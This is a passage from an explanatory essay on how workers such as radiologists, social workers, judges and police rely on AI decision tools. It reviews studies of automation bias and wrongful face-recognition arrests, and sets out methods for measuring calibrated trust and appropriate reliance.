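The workers were better informed than those in Allegheny. They knew which data the model used and that it left out the current allegation. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly remembered that the score only summarised a family's history. That fits the argument for better beliefs, but the experiment varied access to the score, not what workers knew about it. To test the effect of knowledge, an agency would have to give two groups the same score and explain it properly to only one.

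### Counting the same evidence twice

The strongest evidence that workers can misuse accurate information comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from real patients, sometimes with an AI system's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both, and sometimes with neither. They compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

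The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When they could see its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them, but on average they became no more accurate. AI help improved their assessments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but worsened them when the AI was uncertain. It also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Access to clinical history reduced the participants' average error by 4%.

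Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, which the researchers call *automation neglect*, and treated it as separate evidence from their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect.

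A simplified version of their model shows how the mistakes work together:

new odds = radiologist's own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's result is if the patient has the disease than if not. The exponent *b* is the weight the radiologist gives that evidence. The correct weight is 1, and anything lower is automation neglect.

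Suppose 20% of patients have a disease (odds of 0.25). A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts this patient's chance at 40% (odds of 0.67). The AI also reports 40%, based on the same shadow. Its estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 40%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will multiply her odds by 2.67 (0.67 ÷ 0.25) to get 1.78, or 64%. If she also gives the AI only half the proper weight (*b* = 0.5), she will get 52%. Underweighting the AI partly offsets counting the shadow twice, but she still wrongly concludes that the patient is more likely to be ill than healthy.

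Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI's reading too little weight would do no harm by itself, because a radiologist would still adjust her judgment in the right direction, though not far enough. But treating the AI's reading and her own as independent can make her do worse with the AI than without it. They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

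Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether this is a failure of belief or of reasoning. Radiologists may have wrongly believed that the AI had used information they lacked, in which case a short explanation of its inputs might help. Or they may have known that both readings came from the same image and still combined them badly. An explanation probably would not fix everything, since Colombia's police captains often chose the wrong neighbourhood even with the relevant fact and a calculator in front of them.

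### Automation bias in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a more severe failure. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

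| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. For very experienced readers, the share was 63% in both cases.

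These results may differ from those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gave AI too little weight, because the tasks were different. Their radiologists saw genuine probabilities, including many that indicated uncertainty, while those in the mammography study saw a definite category from a system that the researchers had made look perfect. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of producing ten correct outputs in a row. The mammography radiologists had therefore received misleading evidence about the tool's reliability, and some of what looks like blind obedience may have been a reasonable response to that evidence.

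Experience made a difference even though everyone had the same evidence about the tool. As in Allegheny, knowing the work itself helped. Warnings about the tool may help less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. If so, a clinician may have an accurate belief about a tool's overall reliability and still not recognise a particular output as wrong.

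### Judges who barely used a risk tool

Some workers disregard a tool for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced a tool that estimates the chance that a defendant will commit another crime after release. Years of public opposition had led the state's sentencing commission to hide the score from judges. If the estimated risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows only the words "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge order a background report before sentencing. These reports were meant to help judges find people who could safely receive an alternative to the usual sentence.

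For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, and also probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's own analysis found no effect on how often judges ordered reports.

False beliefs about the tool were common. Several judges asked Pruss where on the form the recommendation appeared, and one, who did not believe that the county used such a tool, telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. Most of the judges were therefore ignoring the tool rather than overriding it.

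Correcting these beliefs would probably have changed little. The judges had settled habits about ordering reports, and in many counties the reports contained information the judges could get by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or longer, and a defendant facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail. One judge understood this and refused to cause such a delay "because some computer program said so."

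Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms can't be the main explanation, because a slight majority of the judges supported using risk tools at some stage of a case. Some of the tool's critics were enthusiastic about a different tool. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. They were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, who may therefore have used the tool even less.

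### Workload, monitoring and blame

Checking an output takes time, and a worker with a long queue may follow one that she would otherwise have questioned. Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance. As the radiologists looking for blood clots rejected the tool's output less often, the average number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. The time from order to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours, and death rates among patients hardly changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign of a better workflow. But most of those 3.6 hours may have been waiting, so the figure does not show whether radiologists spent less time examining each scan.

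Monitoring can change a worker's decision without changing her beliefs. Suppose following a wrong score does four units of harm to a family and rejecting a right one does one unit. A screener should then override when the chance of error is above 20%. If her manager counts every override against her, and that feels to her like one more unit of harm, she will override only above 40%. If the manager instead blames her only for overrides that turn out badly, and the blame feels like three extra units, her threshold rises to 50%. In either case, she may know exactly how often the score is wrong and still follow many scores she should reject. Allegheny's screeners described this kind of pressure.

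Monitoring can also turn workers against a tool. Pruss describes earlier research in which Los Angeles police officers, and prosecutors and judges elsewhere, felt that predictive software threatened their discretion and could help managers watch them. Some were slow to cooperate, and some entered data that made the system less useful. Their managers might easily have mistaken this resistance for a judgement about the software's accuracy.

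Not every kind of accountability has these effects. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites an experiment in which making people accountable reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on what people must justify. Someone who has to justify every decision has a reason to examine the case, while someone who has to justify only her overrides has a reason to agree with the tool.

Fear of missing something can push workers to override low scores. In *From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021), 13 children's services practitioners in Britain and the United States considered a hypothetical case of a boy whom a tool rated low risk, apart from some concern about school attendance. They also learned that, a week earlier, their office had closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several said they would now be more cautious, and described feeling worried or "overly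 sensitive".

Snow treats this mainly as bias but accepts that it could be reasonable learning. One missed case is some evidence about the next, but weak evidence if the office has correctly closed hundreds like it. Other practitioners would have overridden the low score because they already believed that poor attendance was a sign of serious trouble. Similarly, Dutch police officers put more trust in recommendations that matched their expectations.

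Nine of the 13 practitioners in Snow's study said they combined the tool with their own judgement, and few described deferring to it. These were self-reports, however, and staff at two of the four sites were not yet using the tool in everyday work.

### Arrests after face recognition matches

Police had strong reasons to reject the face recognition match in several recent wrongful arrests. On 14 July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) recounts that the face recognition company said police must independently corroborate its results. West Fargo's police admitted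 "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools.

The "85% match" in Jacksonville, Florida, led to the arrest of Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. Investigators were looking for a man who had sold a stolen car in a grocery store parking lot in April 2025. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026) reports that Richardson lived 400 miles away and that time cards showed he was at work. He spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. In *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home and job*, Richardson told Action News Jax that the experience was "devastating".

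In September, Payne (2026) reported in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* on another wrongful arrest by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which came out of a child-sex sting. The man, a 38-year-old father identified in the article as Nick, lost $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter. In October, Webster-Bass (2026) reported in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* that the deputy responsible was not on a list of officers considered unreliable.

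The ACLU has identified at least 15 people, including Richardson and Robert Dillon, whom American police have arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition results. In January 2025, a Washington Post investigation, which Vagle cites, reported that police ignored standards after receiving matches and kept using the technology after its flaws were known.

We don't know how often officers correctly reject a match, because the news doesn't cover a detective who looks at a candidate, finds an alibi and moves on. We therefore can't calculate a rate of failed overrides from the 15 arrests. The count of 15 is probably also too low, since some people never learn that face recognition led the police to them.

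The decision rule suggests that these arrests were bad decisions even if the software was fairly accurate. Jailing an innocent person for months is far worse than spending another week on a case, so a small chance of error should be enough to stop an arrest. The chance is often not small, since a search of a large database can return dozens of look-alikes. Police who reject a match as grounds for arrest can still keep the candidate as a lead and check where he was on the day of the crime.

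Officers may have followed the matches because they misunderstood what an 85% match meant, but they may also have had little to lose. A wrong arrest mostly harms the person jailed, and any later payment usually comes from the officer's employer. A Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, who was misidentified and spent nearly a week in jail, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Biometric Update also reported that Detroit paid another man, Robert Williams, $300,000 in 2024. If an officer expects praise for a quick arrest and no penalty for a wrong one, teaching him about similarity scores will solve only part of the problem.

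People who say they distrust AI may still rely on it. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including lawyers, paralegals and judges. Respondents expressed doubts about algorithms, but when deciding whether to issue a warrant in an imaginary case, they relied more on a face recognition algorithm than on an eyewitness or an anonymous informant. They also gave an algorithm's forecast of reoffending more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge.

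That does not prove that they relied on algorithms too much, because eyewitnesses and judges also make mistakes. But it shows that a police department can't assume that sceptical officers will reject a bad match.

### Errors that survive an officer's review

An officer reviewing an AI-written report makes many small decisions to follow or override the draft, usually without thinking of them that way. The number of edits he makes is no better a guide to quality than the number of overrides, because he might change 40 words to suit his own style and still leave in a threat the suspect never made.

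Fluent writing may make such mistakes harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident language from generative models increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Mammography is only a rough comparison, because a radiologist can recheck the image in seconds, while an officer may have to replay an hour of video.

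Measuring which errors officers miss is difficult, even where a department keeps the first draft, as California requires. An error the officer missed appears in both the draft and the signed report, just as an accurate sentence does. Somebody has to compare the signed report with the body-camera recording to find it.

A department could make a rough estimate by planting errors in drafts during training:

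errors missed = errors corrected × (share of planted errors missed ÷ share of planted errors caught)

Suppose officers catch 15 of 20 planted errors and also correct 30 real ones. If the real errors are equally easy to notice, the officers have missed about ten real errors (30 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75). This estimate would work only if the planted errors resembled real ones, and the errors that Draft One can insert are too obvious.

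## Calibrated trust: what it is and how to measure it

Planted errors can test how well an officer checks a draft, but they don't show how much he trusts the software. He might catch 15 out of 20 errors because he expects a lot of mistakes, or because he reads everything closely before signing it. To find out whether his trust is calibrated, researchers have to know what he expects of the software, what he does with its output, and how often that output is right.

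Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controls and similar machines.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Calibration* is the match between how much a person trusts a tool and what the tool can do. The nurse who expected 90% of sepsis alerts to be right, when only about 15% were, showed *overtrust*. If she then began to ignore them all, she showed *distrust*, Lee and See's term for too little trust. Lee and See give real examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost some of the benefit.

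*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a social worker has used two transcription tools, one that makes a serious mistake in 2% of case notes and another that does so in 30%. If she trusts the second only slightly less than the first, her trust has poor resolution.

*Specificity* is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of a tool or a particular moment. A doctor shows *functional specificity* if she trusts her note-taking software to record a patient's history but not to draft the treatment plan. An officer shows *temporal specificity* if he trusts a draft report less when a television was on during the incident.

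### Why average calibration is not enough

Suppose a tool is right in 90% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, and unusual cases make up a fifth of the total. Its overall accuracy is:

(0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 84%

Two workers use this tool. Without it, each would be right 75% of the time in both routine and unusual cases. The first believes the tool is right 84% of the time, whatever the kind of case. Her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, and because 84% is better than her own 75%, she always follows the tool. The second knows how accurate the tool is in each kind of case, so she follows it in routine cases and relies on her own judgement in unusual ones.

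| Right decisions | 800 routine cases | 200 unusual cases | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working without the tool | 600 | 150 | 750 (75%) |
| Always following it | 720 | 120 | 840 (84%) |
| Following it only in routine cases | 720 | 150 | 870 (87%) |

The second worker makes 30 fewer mistakes than the first, with the same tool and the same skill.

Calibrated trust does not require a worker to follow a tool about as often as it is right. If the first worker followed a random 84% of the outputs and decided the rest herself, she would be right only 82.6% of the time (0.84 × 84% + 0.16 × 75%), compared with 84% if she always followed the tool.

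The second worker's advantage depends on her own ability. A novice who gets only 55% of unusual cases right should follow the tool in those too, even knowing that it is weak there. The advantage also depends on recognising which cases are unusual. Each unusual case she decides herself raises her chance of being right by 15 percentage points, from 60% to 75%, but each routine case she mistakes for an unusual one lowers it by 15 points. If she decides all 200 unusual cases herself and also 200 routine ones, she gets 840 decisions right, the same as if she had always followed the tool.

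The tool's errors must also have a pattern that the worker can detect. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to identify, from random ones, which they can't. If all of a tool's errors are random, the best policy is to follow it always or never, depending on whether the tool or the worker is right more often.

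### Questionnaires, choices and rates

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" from 1 to 7. This takes little effort, and it works even where nobody knows whether the tool's output was right. But a rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with an accuracy of 84%, so it can't show whether trust is calibrated. Asking people to estimate how often the tool is right avoids this problem, and researchers did this with the laboratory volunteers who had heard a false reliability figure.

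Ratings are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Stated reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

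Researchers also record people's choices, counting how often they agree with the advice or change their answers after seeing it. An employer can collect these figures automatically, but like the two nurses' override counts, they don't include whether the advice was right.

If researchers know the right answers, they can measure *appropriate reliance*, which means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. They need to report the two rates separately, because an average would hide the fact that someone who accepts everything follows 100% of the correct advice but rejects 0% of the wrong advice.

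Schemmer and colleagues point out that even these two rates can mislead, because people often agree with advice that merely repeats what they already thought. They therefore ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them change their answers. They count only the cases in which exactly one of the two, the person or the tool, was right at the start:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice

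relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

For example, suppose two doctors each receive correct advice in 80 cases and end up agreeing with it in 72, or 90%. The first doctor had already reached the right answer in 70 cases and changed her mind in two of the other ten, so her relative AI reliance is 20%. The second had been right in only 40 cases but changed his mind in 32 of the other 40, so his is 80%. Their agreement rates are the same, even though the first doctor rarely lets the tool correct her.

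This method leaves out cases in which the person and the tool make the same mistake, although those may do the most harm, and it treats every error as equally serious. It also requires a record of what the person decided before seeing the tool's advice, which few workplaces keep. Committing to an answer first may also change how the person treats the advice.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used the simpler rates and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two classified every combination of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. If a worker starts with the right answer, receives correct advice and keeps her answer, the simpler rates count this as appropriate reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. Two studies can therefore report different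 levels of appropriate reliance for people who behaved identically.

### What health researchers measure

Health researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 57 measured trust, some by more than one method.

| How the study measured trust | Number of studies |
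|---|---|
| Ratings and other self-reports | 41 |
| Interviews and other qualitative methods | 19 |
| Observed behaviour, such as overrides | 17 |
| Comparison with whether the AI was right | 6 |

Only about one study in ten could show directly whether trust or reliance was well placed. Twenty-eight of the 57 studies reported that an AI system had increased people's trust, confidence or willingness to use it. These increases aren't necessarily improvements, because more trust is harmful if people already trust a tool too much. Ten studies reported problems such as over-reliance, dismissed alerts or a collapse of trust after an error.

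Strong and colleagues conclude that the research can't establish how far clinicians' stated trust differs from their behaviour, or in which direction. They recommend that future studies collect ratings, record behaviour and compare both with the right answers, while varying the error rate and the time pressure.

### A test with nurses and doctors

A small study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026), did collect both trust ratings and choices. Its participants were 59 registered nurses and nine doctors recruited through a paid online panel. Each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI system. Ten of the recommendations were right, and the researchers had deliberately made the other 11 wrong. Participants accepted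 or rejected each recommendation and answered three questions about their trust in it. They then learned whether it had been right, and gained or lost ten points.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations (680) | 568 (84%) | 112 (16%) |
| Wrong recommendations (748) | 374 (50%) | 374 (50%) |

Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones, on a scale from 1 to 7, before anyone told them which were wrong. Yet they accepted half of the wrong ones. A hospital that had only asked for trust ratings could have concluded that its staff were good at spotting bad advice.

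Participants still did better than if they had accepted every recommendation. Overall, 66% of their decisions were right, compared with the 48% that would have been right otherwise. The averages also don't show that anyone recognised a mistake and accepted it anyway. The same lower average would also result if some participants found a wrong recommendation entirely convincing while others recognised that it was wrong.

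Feedback did not obviously help participants reject wrong recommendations. The first four recommendations were right, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the fifth, which was wrong. Over the whole exercise, participants accepted wrong recommendations more often, 50% of the time, though some of the later mistakes may have been harder to spot. Participants with more than ten years' experience distinguished more sharply between right and wrong recommendations in their trust ratings, but this analysis was exploratory.

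Choudhury and colleagues call the study a pilot, and its figures are a poor guide to what happens on a ward. Its AI was wrong more than half the time, and few hospitals would keep such a tool. Half the participants had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted their 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those answers, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of right ones. The trust rating included a question about how likely people were to act on the recommendation, so it partly measured intention. Because participants did not give their own diagnosis first, the study can't show how often the AI changed their minds.

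### Do explanations help?

The usual remedy for badly calibrated trust is to attach an explanation to each output. The explanation is meant to let workers judge whether the reasons behind the output are good.

Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI's advice was right half the time. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a later experiment with explanations in ordinary sentences. The table gives both sets of results, but the two rows are not comparable because Schemmer and colleagues counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer.

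| | Right advice followed, without explanation | Right advice followed, with explanation | Wrong advice rejected, without explanation | Wrong advice rejected, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 29.6% | 38.9% | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% | 74.6% | 40.0% | 37.7% |

In both experiments, people who saw explanations followed more of the right advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice. The small decreases in the last column could be due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

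Explanations that mainly make people follow a tool more often could still be worth having if the tool is usually right. If we take the second row at face value, explanations for a tool that is right 84% of the time would lead people to follow about 40 more right outputs in every 1,000 and accept about four more wrong ones. With a tool that is right only 30% of the time, the gain would disappear. A hospital that adds explanations to help staff catch the tool's mistakes would not get that benefit in either case.

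Explanations changed what participants in the hotel experiment did, but participants rated their trust at about 4.4 out of 7 with or without explanations, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect.

Some kinds of explanation seem to make an AI's mistakes harder to catch. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples were more likely to adopt right advice than people who saw which features had influenced the AI. But those who saw similar examples were less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Its participants were right about half the time after seeing the AI's answers, although they had read that the AI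 was right about 76% of the time.

Explanations help more when they contain something a person can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. Similarly, a sepsis alert that cites a fast heartbeat, rather than just listing "vital signs" as an important factor, gives a nurse something to check. She may know that the patient has just come back from surgery, which could explain it.

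### Explaining crime predictions to police officers

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants looked at a map and some investigation notes and chose where to send a patrol. A simulated AI system then suggested a place, and participants made a final choice. Some saw no explanation for the suggestion, and others saw one in text, pictures or both. The explanations covered factors such as past crimes, escape routes and the weather, and included a confidence score.

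No form of explanation improved any of the study's measures of appropriate trust for either the officers or the public. Officers who saw text and pictures together rated their trust at 61 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers, but their decisions were no better. The officers chose the right place in about four of eight rounds, and the public in about three.

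With 12 officers divided among four conditions, the difference in their trust could easily reflect who happened to be in which group. The result for the public comes from far more people, but the researchers had to choose the right answer for each round themselves, since nobody can know where a patrol would have prevented an imaginary crime. An explanation could help participants reject a wrong prediction only if something in it, or in the notes, revealed the mistake. The study therefore shows that detailed explanations can fail, but it is weaker evidence about explanations that would expose a real flaw.

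Participants' comments suggest another reason for the failure. Half the officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, reach a similar view from their research with the Dutch police. They think a well-designed explanation can help an officer decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, but that the task and the organisation also matter.

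### Showing the tool's confidence

A simpler remedy is for the tool to display the probability that each output is right. If the tool in the earlier example displayed 90% for routine cases and 60% for unusual ones, the first worker could do as well as the second without learning to recognise unusual cases. This works only if about 60% of the outputs marked "60%" are right, which a similarity score doesn't guarantee.

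Even an accurate confidence score helps only if the worker can do better than the tool when the score is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations than the low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions overall. They had trouble with the same cases as the AI. The paper also describes other research in which cautious wording made people accept less advice without improving their accuracy, and a tool's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did.

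Better calibrated trust therefore does not guarantee better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which displaying a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve their joint decisions with the model. It also cites research in which people did better when the AI overstated its confidence, which is plausible if they had been rejecting advice that was better than their own judgement. An employer could in principle improve average results by misleading its workers, but the workers would then be badly prepared for cases where the tool was wrong.

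Displaying a range of uncertainty in forecasts can also make people less confident in their own decisions, as *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found among people who used forecasts to plan nurses' shifts. Adding the forecasts' past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. But their confidence was not significantly related to their performance, so the loss of confidence was not in itself a sign of worse planning.

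Some of the evidence is encouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites medical research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI that gave confidence scores than with AI that didn't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists displays of uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance, but second opinions and cognitive forcing as helpful. Cognitive forcing means making people think about a case before they can accept the AI's advice, for example by requiring their own answer first. This takes time, which a nurse with a queue of alerts may not have.

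### Workers know things the tool does not

One objection to calibrated trust is that workers shouldn't match their trust to a tool's accuracy. An Allegheny screener who knows that the father on a report is in jail has information that the score lacks. She would be foolish to trust that score as much as usual just because the model does well on average. Schemmer and colleagues make the related point that a person and a tool can together outperform either one alone only if the person contributes something, which she can't do by always following the tool. They call reliance appropriate only when the pair does outperform both, which the participants in their hotel experiment did not achieve with their tool.

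This objection holds against average calibration, but not against trust that varies with the case. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system when it is more accurate than people. The screener who discounts the score because the father is in jail meets that definition.

The reply makes the task harder, though, because workers must also judge their own accuracy, not just the tool's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in a first answer lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. That is sensible only if confident people are usually right, and the nurse-scheduling study found no link between confidence and accuracy. Practice in using tools critically may help workers combine a score with what they know. But where a case has no agreed right answer, neither the worker nor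 the tool has an accuracy that trust could match.

### When the institution decides

Another objection is that employers, rather than workers' trust, determine how far workers rely on a tool. Lee and See partly accept this, writing that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and that it tends to matter less in stable hierarchies that run on procedures. Many police forces and benefits offices fit that description. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a comparison of predictive policing that described the software as an "algorithmic cage" in Berlin, where hierarchical control was stronger, and an "algorithmic colleague" in Amsterdam, where officers had room for professional judgement. An officer under strict control could have perfectly calibrated trust and be unable to act on it. Even where the rules allow overrides, pressure and fear of blame can keep workers from acting on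 their trust.

Institutions also influence trust itself. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. Their trust depended on whether someone had validated a tool locally, whether their institution endorsed it and whether it was clear who would answer for mistakes. Endorsement is a reasonable basis for trust if the hospital has tested the tool on its own patients, but not if it has relied only on the vendor's marketing. Clear accountability may make a tool safer to use without making it more accurate.

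Calibration still matters despite this objection, because somebody has to decide how far to rely on the tool. A manager who makes investigation mandatory above a certain score is deciding for every screener at once, so an error in her beliefs about the tool affects far more families than an error in one screener's. Researchers would then need to study the manager's trust as well as the screeners'. Workers' trust should also matter more as they gain discretion, and *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023) describes flatter organisational hierarchies as a recent trend. But where workers have little discretion, teaching them to trust a tool more accurately will change few decisions.

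### Tools that deserve no reliance

The last objection is that some tools should not be used at all, and that trying to calibrate trust in them makes them look respectable. One retired officer in the predictive policing experiment wrote that "even explanations will not help in trusting fundamentally biased system". Another thought it fundamentally wrong to use AI for such predictions, because "you cannot train a system to do policing".

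One reply is that calibrated trust in a bad tool is low trust. If a crime forecast is no better than chance, an officer with calibrated trust will ignore it, and that will count as a success in a study that measures her trust properly.

But this works only if researchers measure the tool against the right outcome. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research showing that predictive policing can repeatedly send officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of true crime rates. The crimes those patrols record can then make the forecasts look accurate. An officer whose trust matched that measured accuracy would count as well calibrated while helping to over-police those neighbourhoods.

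Workers may also object to a tool for reasons other than its accuracy. Lee and See describe trust as based on a tool's purpose, how it works, and its performance. An officer may accept that a forecast is accurate and still think it unfair to stop people because of where they live. Mehrotra and colleagues deliberately left the ethics of predictive policing out of their study, so even if explanations had calibrated the officers' trust perfectly, that would not have been a reason for a police force to buy the software.
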